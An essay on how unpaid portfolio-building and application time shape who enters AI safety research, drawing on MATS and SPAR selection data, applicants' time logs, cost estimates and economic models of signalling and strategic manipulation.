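# Unpaid portfolio-building and unequal access to entry into AI safety research

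## What newcomers are asked to show before anyone pays them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either because they pursue aims nobody intended or because people misuse them. Some of the work involves experiments in which researchers probe and retrain existing models. Other work uses mathematics to study the properties a safe future system would need. The jobs are in AI companies, universities and small non-profits.

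The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours estimated in its guide *AI safety technical research* that only about 300 people worked on technical approaches to the gravest AI risks in 2022. One fellowship, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), received 2,203 applications for summer 2026. MATS places newcomers with experienced researchers in Berkeley or London for about twelve weeks.

Most people begin with reading or an introductory online course, then apply to an entry programme (a fellowship, course or mentored project for newcomers). A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for …* describes the usual order as taking the course, applying to the competitive paid fellowships in case one accepts them, falling back on the less competitive unpaid programmes, and then trying the paid ones again. A reader of *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*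 ranks the programmes similarly, with part-time unpaid ones at the bottom, full-time paid ones above them and a few elite fellowships at the top.

To move from one stage to the next, applicants show a portfolio of public work they did before acceptance: blog posts, code, independent projects, or replications, in which someone reruns a published paper's experiments to check the results. Selectors treat the portfolio as a signal of ability they cannot see directly. This work is usually unpaid. Critics say the expectation favours people who can afford to work for nothing. Defenders answer that anyone with a laptop can publish a replication, whereas a degree from a famous university takes admission and money, so visible work is the most accessible signal for people without credentials.

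### The advice applicants receive

MATS accepts about 4 to 7% of applicants. It tells prospective fellows that its strongest candidates have "a track record of research or competency relevant to their chosen stream", a stream being a mentor or group of mentors who choose their own fellows. It recommends self-directed research projects, technical boot camps and mentored programmes, and advises people to make their skills visible by publishing blog posts and sharing their findings. It counts publications, blog posts and open-source projects as evidence that a person can do research. In an earlier version of this advice, from 2025, MATS asked for a record of "research or technical work", so the wording is now slightly looser, but MATS still asks for visible evidence.

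MATS does not formally require prior AI safety experience, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, and MATS said in its call for the winter 2027 cohort that it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. Its autumn 2026 application page asked for motivation and "evidence of technical aptitude or research potential". These statements are consistent with the advice about a track record, but an applicant who faces odds of roughly one in seventeen will reasonably read the description of the strongest candidates as the real requirement.

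80,000 Hours suggests replicating papers as practice, then uploading the code to GitHub, a public code-hosting site, or blogging about the progress, because applicants will need to prove that they did the work. It says Google DeepMind's safety team would probably want to interview an engineer who can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. For people drawn to theory, it proposes writing a survey paper in their spare time to show selectors that "you love research so much you do it for fun". SPAR, a part-time programme that matches applicants with mentors for research projects, tells them to describe the tools, models and projects they have worked with instead of claiming experience in general terms.

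Selectors have a decent reason to want this, because a one-paragraph project description on a CV is easy to inflate and hard to check, while code and plots can be inspected. 80,000 Hours also says the best way to become a good machine-learning engineer is to get a job as one, which pays well, but that route suits people who can already get such a job. For someone coming from journalism or public administration, the replication on GitHub is the part of the advice they can act on this month.

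The most drastic version of the advice is to stop applying altogether. An entrant who began a full-time move into the field in March 2025, and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, came to think that applying teaches people to look competent and little else. The entrant recommends that others choose the risk they most want to reduce, find out who is working on it, and write to those people with specific offers of free help. The entrant argues that organisations spend a lot on hiring and would gladly skip the process for someone they have already seen do good work. The argument has some merit, but the entrant says the advice is for people with a sufficient financial safety net. Several replies to the post discuss this condition. One commenter points out that people with children or student loans cannot give up paid work, and reports having seen some of them made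 to feel uncommitted for not doing so. Another, who has no such safety net, says that part-time projects alongside a job are still possible.

The same discussion includes an account of someone who applied to a machine learning training course to learn how to do AI safety projects. The rejection letter mentioned their sparse GitHub page and suggested filling it with such projects.

### The complaint from entrants

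The fullest statement of the complaint was published in 2026 by a woman who had spent fifteen years as an editor in Russian-language media before turning to AI safety, and who had moved to the United States a few years earlier. She describes the usual path as learning the ideas, attending courses and events, producing visible work, networking, volunteering, and eventually becoming recognisable enough for paid work. She thinks this is demanding but plausible for a student, who gives up little income to do it. A person in mid-career has rent or a mortgage, and perhaps dependants or a visa that depends on a job, so they have to build a portfolio alongside paid work. Progress is then slow, and the extra hours come at the expense of sleep, health and family.

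She therefore argues that people who can study, write, volunteer and build for six months without much income are living on a subsidy from savings, family, a partner's wages or unusually light obligations. When a programme rewards their work, its selectors don't see the subsidy that paid for it. A pathway that is open on paper but takes months or years of unpaid work on the side therefore selects for people who can afford to do that work, who may not be the people who would contribute most.

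Of the barriers she lists, an unfamiliar foreign degree or career is among the few that a person can overcome alone, and she says the way to do it is with a concrete public project. She has relied on this approach for her own entry, publishing test sets and software tools for evaluating AI systems. She objects to the lack of pay and to vague advice such as "write publicly", not to portfolios themselves. She also thinks the barriers interlock, so removing one (with a free online course, say) leaves a person stuck behind the rest.

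Her argument has two premises, and she supports the first better than the second. The first is that unpaid work is far harder on some people than on others, which her own history illustrates and few would dispute. The second is that selectors reward unpaid work over other evidence, which shuts out the people who find it hardest to do. Her evidence for this is her own experience of trying to get in, and she says plainly that the post gives one person's perspective and is not a survey.

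Other accounts are similar. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, a newcomer describes starting with volunteer work for two organisations, which two career-advice services then encouraged them to prioritise. By June the two projects, which included user research and the redesign of an events page, were almost complete. A commenter on that account has watched capable professionals spend months learning and volunteering, lose heart at the pace, and leave for other sectors, and wonders whether the system selects people who can afford long uncertainty. Wagner, writing in 2026 about Black applicants, objects that fellowships ask for a track record in a field that until recently made almost no effort to recruit from historically Black colleges, and that selectors then mistake the resulting gap for a lack of interest. These accounts all come from people with a stake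 in the matter, and none includes a count of how many able people leave or never start.

A person can get in without an AI safety portfolio, at least when they have other research to show. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports that a fellow won a place for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their résumé. Eight of the nine streams the fellow applied to rejected them, and the ninth accepted. But the résumé did list one paper on automated planning, two in mathematics and an internship at a well-known technology company, and the fellow also had a university degree. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an account from two years earlier, is less encouraging. It reports that mentors asked mostly about two of the applicant's earlier projects that were close to the mentors' interests, and hardly at all about software engineering.

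### Savings, time, English and location

These accounts involve four advantages. They often occur together, but each works differently, so a programme that removes one may leave the others in place.

Savings determine whether a person can go without income at all. A well-paid engineer with two small children may have plenty of savings but almost no free time, while a recent graduate without a job may have plenty of time but almost no savings. English matters because the field's blog posts, application essays and forums are nearly all in English, and in a particular style of it. The former editor says that writers in this style state their uncertainty and lay out their assumptions. She fears that when people trained in another tradition write differently, readers take it for worse reasoning.

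The fourth advantage is living in or near a hub, a city with many AI safety organisations and events. 80,000 Hours names the San Francisco Bay Area and London as the main ones and adds that remote work is becoming more common. People who live near a hub get informal feedback that improves their portfolios, and they meet people who can vouch for them. The former editor regards distance as the hardest barrier, because someone several thousand miles away cannot join conversations in the corridor, however hard they work.

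### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The MATS application data document one selection round in enough detail to show where visible work enters the decision. The data are a set of 31 unsigned analyses on a public website, dated 10 May 2026, covering five cohorts of applicants. In earlier cohorts, MATS relied mainly on each stream to read its own applications. For summer 2026, it added a central review before applications reached the streams, and the process had three stages. The counts in the table come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

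| Point in the process | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed stage 1, the LLM screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Passed stage 2, the scored rubric, and reached stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% |
| Heard from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Went on the waiting list | 63 | 2.9% |

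In stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation and picked one or more research tracks. Three quarters picked the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models. A large language model removed the 212 applicants, fewer than one in ten, who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It also suggested which applicants suited which streams.

Most eliminations happened at Stage 2, where an LLM graded each applicant's materials against a rubric and 1,187 people were eliminated. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the weights for the empirical track as 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. Before the sum, the research-skills score is multiplied by 100% if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams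 in question, 85% if it is adjacent and 60% if it is distant.

The multiplier matters a good deal for career changers. Suppose two applicants score 3 out of 4 on everything, but one has directly relevant research and the other has equally good research in a distant field. The first gets 3.0. The second gets 0.5 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.9 for research, plus 1.05 and 0.45 for the rest, which makes 2.4. The gap of 0.6 is nearly as large as the gap between the average empirical applicant who reached stage 3 (2.46) and the average one whom the rubric turned away (1.78), judging by group averages in MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. To close it, a newcomer from another field has to acquire relevant research experience, which for people outside universities and laboratories will often mean an unpaid project. The published weights apply to abilities rather than kinds of evidence, so they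 don't show how much a blog post or a replication adds to a score.

In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, streams ranked 28.7% of the empirical applicants in the highest fifth of scores and 0.9% of those in the lowest. An applicant counted as ranked if at least one stream put them on its list of wanted applicants. Part of the gap is automatic, because streams normally never saw applicants whom the rubric had screened out.

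MATS also let through some people who scored below the bar. These included 14 with top results on a coding test and 133 favoured by the advisory stream suggestions. A third group had already trained with one of the mentors, who runs a separate selection. Streams ranked eight of the 14 trainees in that group who had failed stage 2. It is unclear from the figures whether the rubric missed something a mentor could see after working with them or whether knowing a mentor counted for a lot.

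In stage 3 the remaining applicants chose streams and answered each stream's questions. Streams followed up with 519 of them, mostly through an interview or a work test, a timed task resembling the work applied for. The streams ranked 189 applicants. MATS offered places to 126 and kept 63 in reserve.

MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. The former editor would expect this, since people who can keep building and reapplying get further. But perhaps only the stronger rejected applicants try again. According to the analysis, separating the two explanations would take data on how each returning applicant had done before.

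### How far to trust the MATS application data

These analyses have no named author. According to their front page (MATS, 2026), they are meant to inform the design of the autumn 2026 round, and they contain many recommendations to whoever runs it, so the intended readers were almost certainly MATS staff. The notes on method mention a file called CLAUDE.md and a "project memory", both of which belong to Anthropic's AI coding assistant, so an AI system probably did a fair part of the calculation and writing.

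The text of the analysis often disagrees with its tables. The text says that about 600 applicants reached stage 3, but the table of stages lists 804 and another part of the analysis uses 1,064. Different ways of counting applicants who entered by other routes may explain some of this. The front page claims that application materials explain "at most ~25%" of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, yet it lists 34% for one cohort. The summary in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says that the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. On 10 May the front page described the summer programme as having just started, although MATS (2026) had told applicants that it would run from June to August.

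The analysis of the side doors concludes that admitting people on their coding-test results added clear value, but it relies on a poor comparison. Streams ranked 5 of the 14 people admitted this way and none of the 14 lowest-scoring regular entrants. Those regular entrants averaged 0.06 out of 4, far below the average reject, so they can't have barely cleared the rubric and must have come in some other way, perhaps through a different track. A better comparison is all empirical entrants to stage 3, of whom streams ranked 19%. The difference between that and 5 out of 14 (confidence interval 16% to 61%) could easily be luck.

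The analysis has other disclosed weaknesses. It makes no overall correction for its many comparisons and relies instead on findings that recur across cohorts. The cohort-by-cohort models of mentors' ratings in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* are based on 37, 58 and 55 fellows. All of these fellows had already been admitted, so their ratings don't directly show how applicants MATS rejected would have done.

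The basic counts are better supported. The 5.7% offer rate falls within the 4 to 7% range that MATS publishes and was already giving in 2025, before this round. The outline of the process also matches what MATS told summer 2026 applicants to expect: a general application of one or two hours, then references, coding tests, work tests and interviews for those who advanced. It seems reasonable to use the counts in the tables, recompute any percentage that matters, and treat the written conclusions as suggestions from an anonymous colleague.

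Even a flawless version of the 2,203-row dataset would describe only the people who applied. *TilmanR's Shortform* reports, from conversations with able people who could work in AI safety, that some never apply to such programmes because they do not want to move, cannot take on the hours, need financial security or feel that the programme is meant for someone else.

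## Counting the hours and money an applicant spends

The time a person spends trying to enter the field depends on the hours they put into their portfolio, the hours each application takes, how many programmes they apply to in each round, and how many rounds they go through before they get accepted or give up.

total hours = portfolio hours + (hours per application × programmes per round × number of rounds)

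An applicant's unpaid hours can be converted into money in two ways. One is the opportunity cost, which is the wages they would have earned in the same hours. The other is the savings they need to pay rent while they earn no wage. Someone who does all the work in the evenings may need no savings, while someone who leaves a badly paid job loses little in wages but may need large savings relative to their pay. Travel and other cash costs are additional.

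### Months of portfolio work

First-hand estimates of preparation time range from a couple of months to a year. Someone who now teaches for BlueDot, a provider of AI safety courses, tells newcomers to expect upskilling and job-hunting together to take about a year, depending on background, and to make sure they can afford it. *Experiences and learnings from both sides*, a 2023 post on the AI safety job market, says that people can improve their chances a lot "within a couple of months". But improving one's chances falls short of getting a job, and the field was less crowded in 2023. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for the summer 2024 cohort and 2,210 for summer 2026.

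Emily Marais, the freelance web designer who began by volunteering for two organisations, kept doing commercial work throughout but treated it as a side project for six months. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract in the field. Karen Maria Alston, commenting on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes her own path as remarkably similar.

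Hours are a better unit than months for comparing people, because a month of evenings is much less work than a month of full days. The 80,000 Hours benchmark for an engineer is reproducing a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Someone working full time would complete 300 hours in seven or eight weeks. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a post that urges people to offer free help instead of applying, thinks most people can find 4 to 8 hours a week alongside a job. At that rate, 300 hours would take 38 to 75 weeks, about the year the BlueDot teacher suggests.

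Some of those hours are training that the person would need on any route into research, so not all 300 should be counted as time spent only on getting in. None of these accounts separates the hours spent learning from those spent writing up and publishing. An organiser who wants a fair estimate should probably report portfolio hours separately from application hours.

### Hours per application

One applicant logged the time spent applying to seven programmes, mostly for places in 2026. The applicant already had a first-author conference paper on another subject and had done an internship in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

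| Programme | Paid? | Hours | Where the hours went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Yes | 22 | 4 general application, 13 stream applications, 2 coding test, 3 work test | Rejected |
| Astra, at Constellation in Berkeley | Yes | 15.5 | 3 application, 7 work tests, 5 research assessment, 0.5 interview | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | No | 9 | 8 application, 1 interviews | Offer |
| LASR, in London | Yes | 4 | 2 application, 2 coding test | Withdrew before the final interview |
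| ERA | Yes | 3.5 | 2 application, 1.5 interviews | Offer |
| CHAI summer internship | Yes | 3 | 1 application, 2 coding test | Undecided at the time of writing |
| MARS, online and in Cambridge | No | 3 | 1 application, 2 project questions | Rejected in the second round |

The log lists 4 hours for MARS, but the parts of that entry add up to 3. The Astra figure leaves out the 2-hour coding test because Astra accepted the MATS score. With those adjustments, the total is 60 hours, or 20 for each of the three offers.

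Application times vary widely among programmes that select for similar work. ERA made an offer after 3.5 hours of the applicant's time, although the applicant believes that only about 1% of its candidates get one. MATS rejected the applicant after 22 hours. The table doesn't show that some of this work carried over to other applications. Astra reused the MATS references too, and the applicant could paste polished answers from the MATS form into later ones. The first application of a round therefore takes the most time. *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler* argues that people who have lost jobs in technology can add a few AI safety applications to their job search with little extra effort. That seems right for short forms but doubtful for a 22-hour application.

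Two other people who went through MATS spent longer. One, who applied for summer 2024 and had an unusual number of interviews, recorded 31 hours with a timer. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* puts the autumn 2026 round at 35 to 40 hours: 2 on the first form, 4 on tests, 20 to 25 on 14 questions for nine streams, and 10 preparing for one 25-minute interview. The second applicant thinks 24 hours would be more typical for a similar person who chose fewer streams. Both regretted preparing for interviews by reading mentors' past papers closely, which turned out to matter little. A sentence in the invitation describing what the interview will cover would save that time.

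All three logs come from people who got at least as far as a work test, so they overstate what most applicants spend. MATS shortened its general application for summer 2026 so that it usually took one or two hours, and applicants who did not get past the first two stages spent little more time than that.

The timing of these hours also matters. The autumn 2026 fellow had about a week for the tests, references and stream answers, which took 24 to 29 hours on the figures above. The fellow did this during a software internship, but a parent with a full-time job might have to take leave.

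### How many applications, and how many rounds

Extra applications can greatly improve an applicant's chances. At SPAR, each mentor judges applications to their own projects. The program published the share of autumn 2025 applicants who won a place on any project.

| Project applications sent | Accepted to at least one project |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

SPAR recommends applying "as much as your time and energy allow". The logged applicant spent 8 hours on the general form and five projects, two of which had no questions of their own. At that pace, going from two applications to eight would take very roughly ten more hours. This is an easy way to improve the odds, but only for applicants with a free weekend. Both the application and the programme itself are unpaid.

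The table doesn't show what would happen if one person sent more applications, though, because people who send eight may be stronger, better informed about the field or more determined. MATS, which lets people apply to as many streams as they like, provides some evidence for this. Its *10.0 process & design questions* finds that the number of streams a person applied to correlates at +0.43 with their score on the central rubric. Among applicants with similar scores, applying to more streams made only a small difference to whether a stream ranked them. But the rubric rewards relevant experience, and people with free time can build more of it, so comparing applicants with similar scores may also hide part of the advantage this gives them.

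SPAR's own figures suggest diminishing returns from sending more applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, the 13% success rate for people who sent one or two would imply a chance of about 9% each. People who sent four would then succeed at least once 31% of the time, and people who sent eight would do so 52% of the time. The actual figures are 20% and 33%. Either later applications are more hurried or they go to projects that suit the applicant less. The choice of project also matters, since the most popular one drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five.

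About a quarter of the applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort had applied before, so applicants should budget for more than one round. If the chance of an offer stayed at the 5.7% average in each round, three rounds would give a 16% chance of at least one. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that returning applicants' advantage narrows once both groups have reached stage 3 of the empirical track, where streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. It concludes from this that streams do not see the two groups very differently, which is hard to reconcile with returning applicants being ranked at nearly twice the rate.

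It is unclear whether competition is making this worse. The fellowship that published *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, apparently Pivotal, guesses that acceptance rates have stayed about level over two years because the number of places has grown along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The discouraged reader who prompted the post had the impression that entry was getting more competitive.

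### Travel and other cash costs

MATS pays for its fellows' travel and housing, so applicants pay for travel earlier, when they attend conferences or visit a hub. Marais attended a conference in London. The BlueDot teacher lives in Christchurch, New Zealand, and regularly travels to meet people. Neither says what the travel cost, so a budget should use a real fare from the applicant's own city.

Smaller costs matter more where wages are low. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) reports a survey with 156 responses, in which about half named tuition, certification or materials as a financial barrier to joining AI courses. It also lists internet data, transport and access to computing among the hidden costs. The survey covered AI education in general, so it doesn't show how many would-be safety researchers face these costs. But replicating a machine-learning paper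 requires data and computing whether or not the work is about safety.

### From hours to wages and savings

The 3.5% post offers the clearest worked method for pricing an application. Its calculator in effect multiplies the chance of acceptance by the net gain from the fellowship, subtracts the cost of applying, and adds £10 for what the applicant learns by trying:

expected value = chance × (stipend + intangible value − income given up) − (hours × value of an hour) + £10

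The intangible value covers career benefits and any good the person expects to do. For example, an undergraduate with a 2% chance of success values time at £20 an hour and takes 4 hours to apply. If the stipend is £7,500, the intangible value £8,000 and the income given up £3,000, the expected gain from applying is 0.02 × £12,500 − £80 + £10 = £180. A professional on £60 an hour has a 10% chance of the same stipend, places the intangible value at £10,000 and would give up £16,000 in salary. Applying has an expected loss of £20 if the form takes 3 hours and an expected gain of £40 if it takes 2.

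Without the £10,000, the professional would lose £8,500 by being accepted, so applying would not be worthwhile however likely acceptance was. The case for applying therefore depends on a benefit that can't be used to pay rent. The post includes the caveat that its calculator treats every pound as equal, even though giving up salary is different for someone who would save a bit less than for someone who could not cover the rent.

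The calculator also leaves out the portfolio. If the undergraduate spent 300 hours on one, valued at £20 an hour, that adds £6,000, and applying breaks even only at a 49% chance of acceptance. That overstates the cost of a single application, because the same portfolio serves several. Spread over seven, the £6,000 still raises the break-even chance to about 7%, twice the fellowship's base rate. A student who learned a lot from the work might reasonably count only half of the hours.

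The reader who prompted the post raised two other objections. Someone already applying for as many positions as they have energy for gives up another application rather than free time, and that application may have better odds. A few strong candidates may also have most of the chance of getting in, leaving the majority with almost none. The fellowship replied that applicants can account for the first point in the value they put on their time, and that the income given up during the fellowship matters far more than a few hours on a form. The point about income is true for people who get in, but most applicants don't.

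Savings need to be counted separately, and they have to cover the wait for a decision as well as the unpaid work. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026, 19 weeks before the programme starts on 19 January. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises having at least six months more savings than the person plans to use, and preferably a year more. A follow-up in the same discussion recommends having three years of savings before quitting a job. Another commenter has used up most of their savings working full time on AI risk for five years without a salary.

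### The cost of a whole round

Organisers may find it more useful to know the total unpaid work a round demands from all applicants, divided by the number of places it fills. The summer 2026 MATS round had 2,203 applicants. Suppose each spent between 1 hour, the low end of the range MATS gives, and 4 hours, the figure in the log, and that 1,064 people in the third stage each spent the other 18 hours in the log on stream applications, a coding test and a work test.

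- First form: 2,203 × 1 to 4 hours = 2,203 to 8,812 hours
- Later stages: 1,064 × 18 hours = 19,152 hours
- Total: 21,355 to 27,964 hours
- Per offer, with 126 offers: about 170 to 220 hours

This estimate applies one person's log to every applicant, and that person applied in an earlier round. Twelve weeks at MATS are 480 hours of work, so on these assumptions applicants together spend a third to a half as many hours for each place. People who received no offer did about nine tenths of the application work.

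The MATS stage table also lists 804 people at the third stage, not 1,064. The higher count probably includes everyone with a list of stream applications. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* counts people that way for the empirical track and reports 791, compared with 638 in the stage table. If the 1,064 was counted the same way, it is the better figure for estimating applicants' hours, because people who wrote stream applications spent the time whatever stage the records show.

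| Assumption about the later stages | Total hours | Hours per offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,064 people at 18 hours | 21,355–27,964 | 170–220 |
| 804 people at 18 hours | 16,675–23,284 | 130–185 |
| 1,064 people at 6 hours, first form 1–2 hours | 8,587–10,790 | 70–85 |

The last row assumes that a typical person answers one question for each of three streams and takes one 90-minute test. It allows 90 minutes per answer, the top of the range MATS gives for a strong response. This estimate may be more accurate for the median applicant. Only 519 people heard back from a stream, so many of the applicants in the first two rows can't have done a work test. An organiser could easily find out by asking applicants, after the decision, how long each stage took.

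None of these figures includes portfolio work. If each of the 2,203 applicants had spent only 100 hours on a portfolio, the total would be about 1,750 hours per offer, though the same work would also have served other applications.

### Three applicants of equal skill

The people below and their wages, free hours and living costs are invented. Each needs 300 hours for a portfolio and 60 for one round of seven applications, as in the log. Each spends $300 on computing and internet data and nothing on travel. In the savings row, they stop earning, work on the portfolio and applications 40 hours a week for two months, wait four and a half months for a programme to start, and keep the six-month reserve, so they need 12.5 months of living costs.

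| | Student with family support | Full-time engineer with a child | Graduate in a low-wage country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hours a week | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Weeks to put in 360 hours | 18 | 60 | 36 |
| Hourly wage | $15 | $60 | $3 |
| Wages for 360 hours | $5,400 | $21,600 | $1,080 |
| Hours of pay that $300 costs | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Monthly living costs | Family pays | $5,000 | $400 |
| Savings needed to do it full time | None | $62,500 | $5,000 |
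| Time to save that sum | None | 31 months at $2,000 a month | 100 months at $50 a month |

The engineer loses the most in wages and the graduate the least. But that ranking understates the burden on the graduate, who would need more than eight years to save enough to stop working, and for whom the $300 is two and a half weeks' pay. A single long-haul flight could cost more than everything else in that column.

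The engineer could afford the cash out of one month's pay, but finding the time is harder. The work takes 14 months of evenings, and a second round of applications adds ten weeks. If the engineer reaches the later stages at MATS, the stream applications and coding test in the log take 15 hours within about a week, and the engineer has six hours free. The other nine have to come from annual leave, sleep or a partner who looks after the child.

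The student finishes in just over four months. The engineer takes 60 weeks to send off a first set of applications, and by then the student has had 42 weeks to apply again or build something else. Free hours account for nearly all of the difference between them. If the engineer had 12 free hours a week instead of 6, the work would take 30 weeks, less time than the graduate needs.

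## How a signal that costs free time ends up measuring free time

In the invented example of three equally skilled applicants, the student had a portfolio ready 42 weeks before the engineer. A selector comparing their public work during those weeks would conclude that the student was better. Economists have studied when the effort someone puts into a signal reveals ability and when it reveals something else, and their models show what the complaint about portfolios depends on.

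### Spence's condition

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market explains how a qualification can be informative even if it teaches nothing. Employers can't see ability, but they can see who has the qualification. If able people need less effort to get it, they will find it worth getting at a level of difficulty that puts others off, and employers can infer ability from it.

The model requires each further step of the signal to be easier for a more able person than for a less able one. Frankel and Kartik (2019) point out in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that when this holds, a selector can in principle give every applicant the right result, even though all of them are trying to impress.

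Suppose a place in a programme is worth $10,000 to each of two people, and a convincing portfolio takes the more able person 100 hours and the less able person 300. If both value an hour at $50, the portfolio costs the more able person $5,000 and the less able person $15,000, so only the more able person builds one. Now suppose the less able person has a free summer and values an hour at $10, while the more able person would have to turn down contract work at $120 an hour. The portfolio then costs the less able person $3,000 and the more able person $12,000, so only the less able person builds one.

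The sacrifice required to build a portfolio is the number of hours it takes multiplied by the value of an hour to the applicant. Ability lowers the number of hours. Savings, family support and light obligations lower the value of each hour, and they can easily outweigh a difference in ability.

### Ana and Ben

Some people have no spare hours at any price, so we can also work the example in hours. Suppose an applicant's visible score is their ability plus one point for every 20 hours of public work, and applicants spend all their free hours on it. Ana has an ability of 70 and 400 free hours, so she scores 70 + 20 = 90. Ben has an ability of 80 and 100 free hours, so he scores 80 + 5 = 85. A programme with a cut-off of 88 takes Ana and rejects Ben, although his ability is higher.

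If the programme limits everyone to 40 hours, Ana scores 72 and Ben 82, and the order reverses. Ana needs 200 more hours than Ben to make up for a 10-point gap in ability, so any limit below 300 hours would put Ben first. Neither of them reaches 88 in 40 hours, so the programme would also have to lower its cut-off.

A portfolio can mislead about this pair and still be useful across a large pool. Suppose ability and free time are unrelated, ability has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points, and free time has a standard deviation of 100 hours, which changes a score by 5 points. The correlation between score and ability is then 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. In a stronger pool, with the same spread of free time but an ability standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.51 and free time accounts for about three quarters of the variation in scores.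 On these assumptions, portfolios sort a broad pool reasonably well but are a poor way to choose between strong finalists.

### Raising the stakes

Ana and Ben spent every hour they had, but in practice people spend more time when more depends on the result. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models signalling by people who differ in two hidden ways: their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push the visible result above that level. Selectors see only a single result that mixes the two. As the stakes rise, the result becomes a better guide to gaming ability and a worse guide to the natural action.

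Free time fits the definition of gaming ability, though the term is unflattering. *Improving Information*, a set of slides by Frankel and Kartik on the same framework, also lists skill at manipulation, willingness to cheat and how much a person stands to gain.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* extends the analysis to what a selector should do. In simplified form, its central equation is:

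visible score = natural score + weight × gaming ability

The weight is how strongly the decision depends on the score. Ana has a natural score of 70 and a gaming ability of 20, while Ben has a natural score of 80 and a gaming ability of 5. At full weight they score 90 and 85, as before. At half weight each spends half as many hours and they score 80 and 82.5, so Ben is ahead. They tie at a weight of two thirds.

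Frankel and Kartik conclude that the selector should commit to giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify. In their illustration, a naive selector who ignores gaming uses a weight of 1. A selector who keeps re-estimating as applicants adapt might settle at 0.7, where the weight fits the data that result from using it. The best choice would be lower, say 0.6. Reducing the weight slightly from 0.7 adds almost no errors in judging applicants, and it removes some of the gaming. But once applicants game less, the scores become more reliable and the data appear to justify 0.75. If the selector then raises the weight, the gaming returns.

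For an entry programme, this means deciding in advance that portfolios will count for little, announcing it, and keeping to it even in a year when portfolios look unusually informative. The programme could reduce their weight by sorting them into broad bands instead of ranking them. Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, consider a similar change to entrance exams, where students put great effort into small improvements in rank. Ana and Ben would probably fall in the same band, so the programme would have to choose between them on other grounds.

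A small programme may not be able to get this benefit alone. An applicant who sends the same portfolio to seven programmes won't spend fewer hours on it because one of them gives it less weight. Frankel and Kartik similarly note that a bank in a competitive market puts itself at a disadvantage if it deliberately underuses credit data. *Muddled Information* describes how people's actions can become less informative to existing observers when additional observers can see them. Public work is visible to every selector, so each new programme that rewards it may make it slightly less useful to the others.

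The abstract also mentions technology that makes a signal easier to manipulate. If coding assistants doubled what everyone could produce in an hour, Ana would score 110 and Ben 90, and her lead would grow from 5 points to 20.

The assumption of two hidden traits and one visible result fits portfolios well, but the assumption that extra effort is pure gaming, with no value to the selector, fits much less well. Frankel and Kartik also leave out the burden of gaming on the people who do it, so a programme that cares about applicants' unpaid hours has an additional reason to give portfolios less weight.

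### One cut-off for people with unequal costs

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, look at who bears a selector's errors. In their model, improving a score costs one group more than the other. The selector knows these costs but must publish one cut-off for everyone. Candidates then raise their scores if a place is worth the cost, though the extra effort adds nothing to their real quality.

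One cut-off would judge the low-cost group perfectly, and a lower one would judge the high-cost group perfectly. Any sensible choice lies between these two. Hu and colleagues prove that the selector will then always admit some unqualified people from the low-cost group, reject some qualified people from the high-cost group, or do both. Better calibration can't remove these errors while the costs differ and everyone faces the same cut-off.

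Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs, the obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. In their main example, quality is measured from 0 to 1 and a place is worth 1 to each candidate. People in the disadvantaged, high-cost group are truly qualified from 0.3 upwards and those in the low-cost group from 0.4, because the measure understates the disadvantaged group's ability.

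| | Without subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the high-cost group's costs that the selector pays | 0% | 44% |
| Cut-off | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Unqualified people admitted, low-cost group | Quality 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Qualified people rejected, high-cost group | None | Quality 0.3 to 0.348 |

The subsidy lets the selector safely raise the cut-off, and the higher cut-off adds more to candidates' costs than the subsidy removes. Under the example's cost formula, the cost of getting in for a disadvantaged candidate with a quality of 0.35 is 0.47 without the subsidy and 0.99 with it, which is nearly the full value of the place.

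This proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. Hu and colleagues give further examples, including one in which the selector counts a wrongful rejection as twice as bad as a wrongful admission. They also give a safeguard, which is to offer the subsidy without changing the standard.

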